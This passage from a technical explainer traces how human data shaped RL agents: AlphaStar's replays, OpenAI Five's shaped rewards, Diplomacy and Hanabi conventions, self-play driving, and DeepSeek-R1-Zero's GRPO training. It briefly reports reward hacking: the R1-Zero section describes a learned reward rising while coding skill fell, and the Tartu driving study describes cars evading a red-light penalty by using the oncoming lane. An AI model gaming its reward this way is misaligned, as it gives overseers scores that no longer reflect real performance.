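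Many of the 10^26 possible actions at each step have nearly the same effect, so that number overstates the difficulty. The bigger obstacle is that a strategy may work only after a long series of correct choices. If it needs 20, and a beginner gets each one right 10% of the time, the chance of completing the series in one game is 0.1^20, or 10^−20. Even over a trillion games, the chance of completing it once is only about one in 100 million. An agent that has learned from people and gets each choice right 80% of the time completes the series in 0.8^20, or about 1.2%, of its games, which is frequently enough for RL to reinforce it.

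This calculation assumes that an agent gains nothing from completing part of the series. If every step helped a little, RL could learn the steps one at a time. In StarCraft, a half-learned strategy often makes an agent play worse, as when it first tries to use aircraft. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem in Dota. An agent is less likely to explore a series thoroughly the longer the series is and the more harm a deviation does.

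StarCraft strategies also beat each other in cycles. DeepMind's October 2019 announcement of the AlphaStar results uses the example of rock-paper-scissors. An agent that plays only itself may switch from rock to paper, because paper beats rock, then to scissors, and then back to rock without having improved.

### What AlphaStar took from human replays

Vinyals and colleagues used the replays in three main ways. First, AlphaStar learned to imitate players from the top 22% of the rankings, then trained further on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. This further training raised its win rate against Elite, one of the game's built-in bots, from 87% to 96%.

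Second, the KL penalty towards this imitation policy kept the agent trying a wide range of human strategies during RL. (Researchers later used KL penalties to make programs fit human partners.)

The third was z, a summary of a human player's strategy. It lists the first 20 units and buildings the player made, and which kinds of units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. In some training games, AlphaStar received the z of a randomly chosen replay and earned a bonus for following it. For the build order, the bonus depended on the edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the agent's list into the human's. If the human list begins worker, worker, barracks and the agent leaves out the second worker, the distance is 1. The bonuses made the agent practise strategies it might otherwise have dropped before learning to play them well. In its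 ranked games against people, AlphaStar had no z and chose its own strategy.

The team measured what each use of human data contributed:

| Human data used | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no RL | 936 |
| Imitation, then RL | 1,020 |
| Imitation, then RL with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| Imitation, then RL with the KL penalty and z | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never acts is rated 0, the game's Very Easy bot 418 and its Elite bot 603. The agent trained without human data had learned something but was still far weaker than the Very Easy bot.

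RL that used imitation only as a starting point added 84 points to imitation alone. The KL penalty, which kept pulling AlphaStar back towards human play during RL, added another 380. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the head-start view, in which the agent needs human examples only at the beginning. As with the components of the first AlphaGo, though, the size of each gain may depend on the order in which the researchers added the components.

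The experiment was also much smaller than AlphaStar's full training. It used one map and one match-up, Protoss (one of the game's three races) against Protoss, and stopped after 10^10 steps. At the 50,000 steps per second that Vinyals and colleagues give for each agent, that is about 2.3 days, compared with 44 days for the full run. The agent without human data learned very slowly in that time, but the experiment doesn't show how well it would have played after longer training.

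That agent was also at a disadvantage because the team had tuned its network design for imitation and given it no substitute for the replays, such as a reward for gathering resources. DeepMind wrote in October 2019 that without some prior knowledge there would be "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies. The experiment supports this for AlphaStar's method, but prior knowledge need not come from replays.

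### League training and the results against people

To deal with cycles, DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league, a growing collection of agents and frozen copies of their earlier versions. The main agents train to beat all the others. Main exploiters train to beat the current main agents, which exposes weaknesses for the main agents to fix. League exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat. Exploiters regularly restart from the imitation policy, so they too depend on human replays.

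A main agent plays about half its games against old opponents, and it plays more often against those that are more likely to beat it. One rule gives each opponent a weight of (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's chance of beating it and p controls how strongly the rule favours hard opponents. With p = 2 and three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. The agent then plays 71% of these games against the hardest opponent and about 1% against the easiest.

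In the smaller experiments, adding main exploiters raised the main agent's Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Plain self-play reached 1,519, nearly as high as the standard mixture of opponents, but its agents forgot more about how to beat earlier opponents. Their win rate against their toughest past opponent averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the methods that kept older opponents in the mix. In the full league, Vinyals and colleagues found around 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included an exploiter, but only about 200 among the main agents alone.

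AlphaStar then played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service, with limits on its speed and on how much of the map it could see at once. The version trained only to imitate people ranked above 84% of players. After 44 days of league training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8%, with ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. This is Grandmaster level, the game's top rank, but not clearly superhuman. Dario Wünsch, a professional player who worked with the team, was rated about 6,335.

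An earlier version had beaten Wünsch and another professional, Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each in December 2018. It had looser speed limits and could see every visible part of the map at once. Komincz later beat a prototype that DeepMind had trained for only seven days and that had to move a camera to see different parts of the map.

Imitation made AlphaStar more human-like in some ways. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January announcement of the first matches, partly credits the replays for the program's moderate rate of about 280 actions per minute. Many earlier bots made thousands. Komincz described a "very human style of gameplay" that he hadn't expected. But after the October results another professional, Diego Schwimer, called AlphaStar's play "unimaginably unusual" and attributed this to the league. The penalty for departing from human play evidently still allowed AlphaStar to develop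 its own strategies.

### What OpenAI Five used instead

Dota 2 is played by two teams of five. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and each team tries to destroy a building in the other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, during which OpenAI Five made roughly 20,000 decisions, with an average of 8,000 to 80,000 actions available at each. The program started from random parameters and played 80% of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. It used human game data only to vary the items that heroes bought during training, partly by sampling from what people usually buy.

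| What the learner needed | AlphaStar | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| A way to start | Imitation of human games | Rewards for useful steps |
| Choice of what to build or buy | Human strategies as guidance | Item lists written by people |
| Varied experience | KL penalty, human strategies and a league | Randomised games and older opponents |

OpenAI Five received rewards long before the end of a game. At the start of the project, members of the OpenAI team used their own knowledge of Dota to choose which events to reward, including ones that players generally agree are good. Each hero gained 5 points for winning and 0.006 for each unit of gold, and lost 1 for dying. Early in a game, 1,000 gold was worth about 6 points, more than a win, before the program subtracted the opposing team's average reward. All rewards except the one for winning shrank by 40% for every ten minutes of play, because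 heroes become so powerful late in the game that those stages would otherwise dominate training.

Berner and colleagues also tested a version whose reward depended only on winning or losing. It learned much more slowly but eventually beat a hand-coded bot consistently. It reached 155 on TrueSkill, a rating scale on which a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. The hand-coded bot was rated about 105, and the version that beat the world champions was rated 254. OpenAI Five therefore did not need the early rewards to start learning Dota, but the experiment was too small to show whether it could have become a champion without them.

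Perhaps Dota is easier to start learning than StarCraft, since each copy of the network controls one hero and doesn't have to build an army. The reward test also kept OpenAI Five's scripts, which removed some of the hardest choices. The scripts decided which abilities a hero improved, which items it bought and which it kept ready to use, and they controlled the courier that delivered the items. Because people wrote them, the scripts were a more direct form of human knowledge than AlphaStar's replays.

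The team sometimes gave the network control of something a script had handled, such as "buyback", which lets a dead hero pay to return at once. The network at first used buyback worse than the script had. Players on both sides then adapted to games full of bad buybacks, and the program's overall skill fell. The team avoided this by introducing the new control in only a few games and gradually increasing the share.

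Randomisation also made exploration easier. Roshan, a powerful monster, kills weak heroes, so early versions learned to avoid it and might never have discovered that they could beat it later. OpenAI set Roshan's health at random between zero and the normal amount. In some games even a weak team could then kill it and collect the reward, so the agents could learn to attack it before they were strong enough to face it at full health. This greatly shortened the long and unlikely series of steps needed to discover the reward, without showing the agents any examples.

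OpenAI also simplified the game by limiting OpenAI Five to 17 of the 117 heroes and removing items that let a player control several units at once. Vinyals and colleagues cited these restrictions, the scripts and the lack of a camera limit when they compared OpenAI Five with AlphaStar. The hero restriction may matter less than it seems, because training with 80 heroes slowed early learning by only about 20%, though nobody tested the larger pool in a full run.

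Finally, OpenAI used a great deal of computing power. Training took ten months and, at its peak, used 1,536 GPUs to update the network and 172,800 processor cores to run games. Much of this computation went into adapting the same network to software changes by OpenAI and Dota's developer. OpenAI later trained a second program, Rerun, from scratch on the final setup. Rerun took two months and about 20% as much computation, and it won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. The older program had levelled off at a lower skill, so early training can limit a program's later skill even when it includes no human games. But Rerun also benefited from better training settings that the team had found while training OpenAI Five.

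OpenAI Five lost both its games against professionals at The International, Dota's main tournament, in August 2018. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, 2–0. OpenAI then opened it to the public, partly to see whether people could find a reliable way to exploit it. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, although 3,140 of those wins came from opponents who left early. Its 42 losses were to 29 different teams.

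OpenAI Five's style became more human as it improved. Early versions relied on large fights and had no plan if those went badly, while later ones concentrated resources on their strongest heroes, as people do. The final version still moved heroes around the map more than people do, and it more readily attacked with badly injured heroes and used powerful abilities. Berner and colleagues note that the rewards they set probably influenced this style, so the resemblance to people may not have come from self-play alone.

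OpenAI's researchers also tried to read OpenAI Five's plans from its memory by training small networks to predict who would win and whether each hero would soon help destroy a particular building. In the first game against OG, two heroes approached a tower, and the predicted chance that they would help destroy it rose, then fell to zero after human players chased them away. These predictions make the program's behaviour easier to follow, but predicting an attack from the memory doesn't necessarily mean that the memory contains a plan that causes it.

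### StarCraft with less computing power

In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tried to repeat AlphaStar's training on far less hardware at the Chinese company Tencent. Their system generated game data at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and processed it at about 1/30. They trained only Zerg against Zerg on one map. Their copy of AlphaStar's method still used human replays, but within days its main agent repeatedly narrowed its play to one of two early attacks.

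They responded by adding more human knowledge. They picked out six sets of replays, each featuring a particular unit or strategy, and trained an imitation policy on each as a starting point for exploiters. They also wrote rules for a few critical situations, such as building the structures needed for anti-air units after seeing enemy aircraft. A KL penalty pushed the main agent to follow these rules. An agent might face such a choice only once in thousands of steps, so learning it by trial and error would have taken a very large number of games.

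Han and colleagues' policy for imitating human play was much weaker than AlphaStar's, and they argued that keeping the main agent close to it prevented efficient improvement. They added a second KL penalty that kept the agent close to its own version from about 12 hours earlier, and the agent then improved much faster. Because they kept the original penalty, this doesn't show how much that penalty had been holding the agent back. After 57 days of training, the program had won 24–0 against two Master players, whose main race was not Zerg, and 11–1 against two Grandmasters.

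Training with less computation doesn't always require handwritten rules. In *SCC*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2021) used about a tenth of AlphaStar's computation and no such rules. Their program beat two top professionals 2–0 each, though it played only Terran against Terran on one map. They still used imitation, a KL penalty and strategies sampled from replays. They also found that exploiters rewarded only for winning had great difficulty discovering and mastering the "reaper rush", a common early attack. Adding a reward for following human examples of the attack solved this.

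The program needed few examples, though. In one comparison, imitating 4,638 replays gave about the same peak win rate against the Elite bot as imitating 105,034, slightly above 70%. The larger set became more useful when Wang and colleagues trained on bigger batches, and replays by stronger players helped more than additional replays by weaker ones. Human data can thus make exploration much easier without covering most of the game. In a much smaller StarCraft II task, *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration* (2022) used only one human demonstration to set the starting positions and difficulty of the training games, and its agent matched the human expert.

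Other small projects also relied on imitation or a simpler set of choices. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) describes an agent that first imitated about 18,000 games and then improved through RL, on one home computer. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for StarCraft by Abstract Forward Models and Transfer Learning* (2019) describes an agent that could choose only among large, ready-made actions. The agent beat a novice 5–0 and a modestly ranked player 4–1 on a small map, after both players agreed not to block the entrance to their base.

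No agent that started from random parameters seems to have reached top human level in the full game of StarCraft II since AlphaStar. DeepMind's follow-up, *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), instead set up a benchmark for learning from a fixed collection of games by players in the top 22%. Recent projects often use language models, which have already learned from human text. An agent built on GPT-4o in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) won 65% of its games against a mid-level built-in bot. *JEV-Star* (2026) combines fast control of the game with planning by a language model.

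## Diplomacy, Hanabi and driving, 2020 to 2026: tasks where human conventions matter

In StarCraft, human replays helped AlphaStar learn strategies that were very hard to find by trial and error. Cooperating with people raises a different problem, which extra training doesn't solve. Several ways of cooperating may work equally well, and a program that has practised only with copies of itself may settle on one that people don't use.

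### Why self-play is safe in some games and not in others

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Self-play in such a game aims for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that this works without human data because, in a balanced game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. For example, a player who chooses rock, paper or scissors at random, each a third of the time, breaks even on average against any opponent. Go and chess are two-player zero-sum games. So is Dota 2 as OpenAI Five played it, because the heroes on a team shared all their information and so amounted to one player. But the guarantee applies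 only to an exact equilibrium, which real training runs only approximate, and KataGo still lost to opponents who surrounded its loops of stones.

Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are playing a different kind of game. Each gets 1 if they pass safely and 0 if they crash:

| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| You keep left | 1 each | 0 each |
| You keep right | 0 each | 1 each |

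Suppose a learner starts by keeping left 51% of the time. When it drives with a copy of itself, keeping left gets an average reward of 0.51 and keeping right gets 0.49. RL therefore makes keeping left more likely, which widens the gap, until the learner always keeps left. Had it started at 49%, it would have ended up always keeping right. Both kinds of learner get a perfect score with their own copies, but a left-keeper and a right-keeper crash every time they meet. Longer training wouldn't help, because neither has made a mistake that the reward could correct. The learner needs outside information about which side people use.

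Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest case where human conventions matter. An agent that learned from scratch to play a cooperative game with open-ended messages would almost certainly not write them in English.

Self-play has produced superhuman programs for six-player poker, where players have little reason to cooperate, so having more than two players doesn't by itself make self-play fail. According to *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023), self-play also prepares an agent for new opponents if the game is close to a set of separate two-player contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

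### Hanabi: high scores with copies, low scores with strangers

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other hints about what they hold and try to play cards of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example of a convention that self-play can produce, in which the hint "blue" means that the partner should play their leftmost card, whatever its colour. This works very well with a partner who learned the same convention, and badly with anyone else.

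Researchers measure the problem with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) used cross-play as a cheap substitute for tests with people. It also proposed Other-Play, which randomly relabels the colours during training so that agents can't give "blue" a private meaning. Agents could still agree that a colour hint, whatever the colour, stood for a particular move.

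*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) compared Other-Play with a stricter method in three-player Hanabi. Off-Belief Learning trains an agent to interpret its partners' moves as if they followed no conventions, so a hint conveys only its literal content. The last column shows games with Clone Bot, which imitates human players.

| Training method | With its own copies | With other training runs | With Clone Bot |
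|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| Off-Belief Learning, first level | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |

Off-Belief Learning lowered the agent's score with copies of itself by about 3.5 points, but the agent then played almost as well with agents from other training runs. Its score with Clone Bot rose by less than a point. Clone Bot's mistakes may partly explain why the gain was small, but removing an agent's private conventions does not teach it the human ones.

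People can also write the conventions down. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), language-model agents write Hanabi programs that must play with independently written partners. Every agent receives the same description of the H-group Level 1 conventions, along with a warning that the program with the best self-play score may not be the best partner.

### Diplomacy from scratch

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to form alliances through their moves. Like the drivers, two allies attacking a province together have to choose compatible actions, but they have many more options. One has to move in while the other supports exactly that move. If both move in, they block each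 other, and if both give support, nobody attacks.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) built DORA, an agent that learned the game without human examples, starting with randomly initialised policy and value networks. A player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders, so DORA sampled a few from its policy network and looked for better ones by changing the orders of neighbouring units. It then computed an approximate equilibrium among these candidates and trained both networks on the result. People supplied the rules, the scoring and the idea of changing neighbouring units' orders together.

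DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. It averaged 87% over 26 games against top players, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck, even though the players could practise against it first. However, an agent trained specifically to beat DORA won 90.5% of the time.

The results were different in the seven-player game. When a game ends in a draw, each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all players' squared centre counts. If three survivors hold 16, 10 and 8 centres, they score 61%, 24% and 15%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each. The researchers tested agents by placing one among six copies of another. These agents included SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games.

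| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot did far worse among DORAs than DORA did among SearchBots, so DORA wasn't simply weak. Even two DORAs that differed only in their random starts did badly when they played each other. The agent that started from human games learned by a similar method, but a fixed policy trained on those games proposed orders during self-play. This agent did very well among human-like players and very badly among DORAs, so an agent's success depends heavily on the other players' conventions.

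### Keeping search close to human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced piKL, a search method with a KL penalty. Each player chooses a policy π to maximise:

expected reward − λ × KL(π, τ)

Here τ is the anchor, a fixed policy that imitates people, and λ is the weight on staying close to it. (AlphaStar's designers used a similar penalty mainly to help exploration.) If Q(a) is the expected reward of action a given what the other players do, the best policy is:

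π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose the human drivers in the road example keep right 90% of the time, and the learner expects the other driver to do the same. Keeping right earns 0.9 on average, and keeping left earns 0.1. The human odds are 9 to 1 in favour of keeping right, and the formula multiplies them by exp(0.8/λ). With λ at 1, the odds become 20 to 1, so the learner keeps right 95% of the time. With λ at 0.1, they become about 27,000 to 1, so the learner keeps right more consistently than the people it learned from.

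When two actions earn the same reward, the anchor determines the choice between them, even if λ is small. But a weak penalty can't reverse an established convention. If all the other drivers keep left, a learner with λ at 0.1 also keeps left, at odds of about 2,400 to 1.

In Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues found that search with a KL penalty weight (λ) of 0.1 predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation policy did, while scoring 1.4 times as much. A λ of 0.001 gave a higher score and better predictions than search with no penalty. DORA's most probable order matched the human one only 29.1% of the time. In chess, adding a tree search to the Maia model of 1900-rated players raised its accuracy from 53.2% to 54.3% and made it stronger. That search has a similar effect to a KL penalty because it favours moves that are likely under the human-trained policy. Searching for better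 moves can therefore make a program more human-like, as long as the search stays close enough to human play.

In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues built piKL into DORA's self-play training and named the resulting agent Diplodocus. When it predicts the other players' orders, it draws their λ at random from a range, because some people follow habit more closely than others. It chooses its own orders with a low λ. In effect, it predicts human-like play from the others and looks for a strong reply.

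They compared agents with the same network architecture in a population made up mostly of human-like programs:

| Agent | Use of human games in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting point only | 15% |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting point, and a fixed human policy to propose orders | 20% |
| Diplodocus-High | KL penalty with larger values of λ | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | KL penalty with a wider range of λ | 29% |

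Starting from human games barely helped, because DNVI drifted away from human play as it trained. Silver expected more RL to remove the mistakes a Go program had picked up from people, but in Diplomacy RL also removes the conventions that make an agent a good ally, so the human influence has to continue throughout training. The agents in this table also used different search methods, but DORA and DNVI still did far worse than Diplodocus-High when all three used the same search.

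The researchers also ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who didn't know which player was the program. Diplodocus-High ranked first by Elo among the 43 participants who played at least five games, with an average score of 27%. Diplodocus-Low ranked third with 26%. DORA ranked 32nd with 13%, close to the 14.3% average, though it was superhuman in the two-player game. Each program played only 50 games, so the results don't establish that Diplodocus is better than the best people.

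Three Diplomacy experts reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to work with. One wrote that DORA attacked too many people at once without considering that this would turn them against it. Another said it failed to allow for vindictiveness. DORA trained against copies of itself, so it would not have encountered grudges in training unless holding one improved the copies' own results.

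The same method also suits purely cooperative games. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applied piKL to Hanabi, again with a fixed anchor to stop the agent drifting from human conventions.

### Writing the conventions of driving into the reward

A self-taught driving system can learn conventions from human driving, or its designers can build them into the reward. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. In their simulator, GIGAFLOW, one network controls every road user. The network trained on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving in under ten days on eight GPUs, without any human driving data. Agents were rewarded for reaching their goals and staying in their lanes, and penalized for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh acceleration.

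The weights on these terms varied at random between agents, and no agent could see another's weights. Each agent therefore had to cope with both cautious drivers and drivers who ran red lights, which makes it harder to rely on a private convention. The resulting policy beat the best specialised programs on three benchmarks, two of them based on recorded real-world scenes. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents, but the same policy controlled the surrounding traffic, so this figure is weak evidence about driving among people.

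In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and got much worse results. Some of their cars avoided the red-light penalty by driving around the stop line in the oncoming lane. In another test, two cars approached a junction where the one on the side road should give way. The cars had learned to coordinate with each other, but not by this rule. They never collided in 63 scenarios, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the stop lines from the cars changed the result in only one scenario.

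Their networks were about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's, and they deliberately set no penalty for crossing a stop line, so this isn't a close replication. It does show how much the driving depends on the details of the reward. They hadn't found a general way to compute whether a car had given way properly, and suggested learning such behaviour from human data.

### Half an hour of human driving

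Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human data a self-taught driver needs. They trained an anchor policy to imitate 200 nine-second recordings of human driving, 30 minutes in all, from a dataset published by the robotaxi company Waymo. They then trained a new policy from random parameters by self-play for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. This took 15 hours on one consumer GPU. The reward was +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

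Self-play training included a penalty of 0.075 × KL(anchor, policy). This reverses the order of the two policies in piKL, so the penalty is greatest when the learner almost never does something that people often do.

In the tests, the policy controlled one car in each of 10,000 new scenes while the other cars replayed their recorded movements. A collision counted as the policy's fault if its car was moving towards a vehicle in front of it. SMART, the imitation model in the comparison, had learned to predict recorded traffic.

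| Training | Human driving used as examples | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal with neither a collision nor leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure self-play | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
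| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Adding 30 minutes of human driving data to self-play training cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data made little difference. But the car also left the road more often, so its overall success rate hardly changed.

The anchor changed how the car drove as well as how often it crashed. With pure self-play, the car drove fast, squeezed through gaps and finished its trips in an average of 3.8 seconds. With the anchor, trips took 6.4 seconds, and the car kept a greater distance and gave way at junctions. Its crashes were also less severe, and the share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

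Replayed traffic favours human-like policies because it doesn't react. The recorded cars won't brake for a driver who arrives early, as real people might. A car that follows the original driver's path and timing is almost automatically safe, because the original trip usually ended without a crash. Cornelisse and colleagues also tested 200 difficult scenes with simple rule-based traffic that does react, and found a smaller benefit. The anchor from 30 minutes of driving reduced at-fault collisions from 3.8% to 2.8%, compared with a fall from 4.9% to 2.6% in the same scenes with replayed traffic. They didn't test the policy with live human drivers.

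The 30-minute figure also covers only the driving that the anchor imitated. Self-play took its road layouts, starting positions and destinations from 50,000 recorded scenes. With only 10 scenes, the at-fault rate was 14% with or without the anchor. Pure self-play used the same scenes, so the comparison is fair, but both policies learned using records of human driving.

Other researchers disagree about how much human influence is desirable. *SPACeR* (2025) anchors self-play to a large model of human driving. Cornelisse and colleagues say that model was trained on the full Waymo dataset of 500,000 scenes. *TerraZero* (2026) uses no demonstrations and argues that imitation ties a policy to recorded driving, when self-play could explore beyond it. This argument is good for finding better ways to steer out of a skid, but weak for deciding who goes first at a junction, where the best choice depends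 on what other people expect.

Half an hour of human driving was probably enough because the anchor needed to learn so little from it. The 30-minute anchor completed only 37% of the test trips when it drove by itself, so most of the driving skill must have come from self-play. The anchor was needed mainly to favour human habits among the many ways of driving that earned the same reward. In the two-driver game, seeing one person drive past would be enough to learn the convention. Diplomacy and Hanabi have many more conventions, and the piKL studies didn't measure how few human games are needed to learn them.

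## DeepSeek-R1-Zero, January 2025: reinforcement learning without worked examples

In Diplomacy and driving, human data helped a learner choose among habits that worked equally well. In 2024, many researchers thought language models needed examples for something more basic, to learn what good reasoning looked like before RL could improve it.

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by RL to write a long chain of thought before answering, but it gave few details of the method. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) proposed a plan for reproducing o1 in *Scaling of Search and Learning*. After pretraining, developers would fine-tune the model on examples of requests and good replies. They would then give it six "human-like reasoning behaviors", including breaking a problem into parts, proposing alternatives and correcting mistakes, through worked examples or prompts that asked for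 them. RL would begin only after these stages, using search to find good solutions and, ideally, rewarding intermediate steps as well as final answers.

DeepSeek's earlier RL work had also relied heavily on supervised data, according to the first version of *DeepSeek-R1*. Some methods needed less. In STaR, for example, a model writes its own chains of thought and is then fine-tuned on the ones that reach the right answer.

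DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without worked examples, search or rewards for intermediate steps. The team suspected that examples would do harm, partly because people's written solutions tend to leave out the checking and rethinking that went into them.

### The template, the rewards and the problems

R1-Zero started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek had pretrained on web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English. This text included a lot of mathematics and code, so the model had been trained on a great deal of human reasoning before reinforcement learning began.

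In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo and colleagues report that they put every question into the same template, a short description of a conversation in which an assistant thinks a problem through and then answers it. The reasoning and the answer go between separate pairs of tags. The team left out any advice on how to reason, such as checking the result, because they wanted to see what RL would produce by itself.

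The reward had two parts with equal weight. The accuracy reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The format reward depended on whether the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. Developers had already used RL to make chatbots more helpful, but that kind of reward depends on subjective preferences, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* points out.

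| Kind of problem | Number | How a program checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Compares it with a reference number, expression or equation |
| Programming contests | 17,000 | Runs the code on hidden test cases |
| Fixing bugs in real software | 8,000 | Runs the software's own tests |
| Science, mostly chemistry and biology | 22,000 | Compares the choice with the correct option |
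| Logic and puzzles | 15,000 | Compares it with the correct option or number |

This list may be incomplete, because the length of R1-Zero's run implies a larger set of about 208,000 questions. People wrote most of the problems, for exams, contests and software projects, but programs generated some of the puzzles.

DeepSeek decided against training a second network, called a reward model, to score the answers. One reason was reward hacking, in which the learner finds answers that score well without being good. Retraining the reward model to fix this takes more computation and complicates the process. The team saw reward hacking when it used a learned reward model for helpfulness, as the reward kept rising while the language model got worse at programming contests.

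The team also tried the kind of tree search used to train AlphaGo Zero. But a piece of text can continue in far more ways than a game of Go. When the researchers limited the number of branches, the search tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. They also struggled to train a value network that could judge unfinished reasoning. R1-Zero therefore learned only from the results of complete answers.

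### Comparing answers to the same question

The RL algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had developed for earlier models. For each question q, the model writes a group of G answers, o(1) to o(G), and each receives a reward r(i). The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group:

A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

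Training adjusts the parameters θ to maximise the following objective, averaged over the answers and over many questions:

min(ρ(i) × A(i), clip(ρ(i), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A(i)) − β × KL(i)

Here ρ(i) is the probability of answer i under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the version that generated it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so once a correct answer has become much more likely, raising its probability further doesn't increase the objective. The term β × KL(i) is R1-Zero's weak KL penalty, which mainly made the model change more slowly.

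Suppose the model writes eight answers in the right format and two are correct. The format reward is the same for all eight, so it has no effect on the advantages. The accuracy rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. (R1-Zero's actual groups had 16 answers.)

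At the start of an update, ρ is 1 for every answer, and the update amounts to AlphaGo's early RL rule with the advantage in place of z:

change in parameters ∝ A(i) × gradient of log π(o(i)|q)

where π(o(i)|q) is the probability the model gives to the whole answer. As in Go, the update also reinforces bad steps in correct answers, but habits that are more common in correct answers spread. If the model checked its work in one of the two correct answers and one of the six wrong ones, the two effects are +1.73 and −0.58. They add up to +1.15, so checking becomes more common, although nobody rewarded it directly.

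If all the answers in a group are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about accuracy from that question. If the model solves a question 1% of the time, a group of 16 answers has only a 15% chance of including a correct one. The base model must therefore be able to solve some of the problems already. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but they didn't improve meaningfully on its main mathematics test. Their answers grew longer but became repetitive.

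The more common algorithm, PPO, trains a value model to predict the reward from a partly written answer. That model is usually about as large as the language model, and the reward is hard to predict because later steps in a long chain of thought may reverse earlier ones. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. In DeepSeek's comparison on a smaller model, PPO with its usual λ of 0.95 did much worse than GRPO, but with a λ of 1 it did nearly as well. This λ plays a similar role to the λ in TD-Gammon's rule.

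### What R1-Zero learned

DeepSeek's main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. R1-Zero's average score rose from 15.6% at the start of RL to 77.9%, though the first preprint reported a final score of 71.0%. When the researchers took the most common of many answers to each question, the score was 86.7%. Voting filters out scattered mistakes, as it did with the chess networks that imitated weak players.

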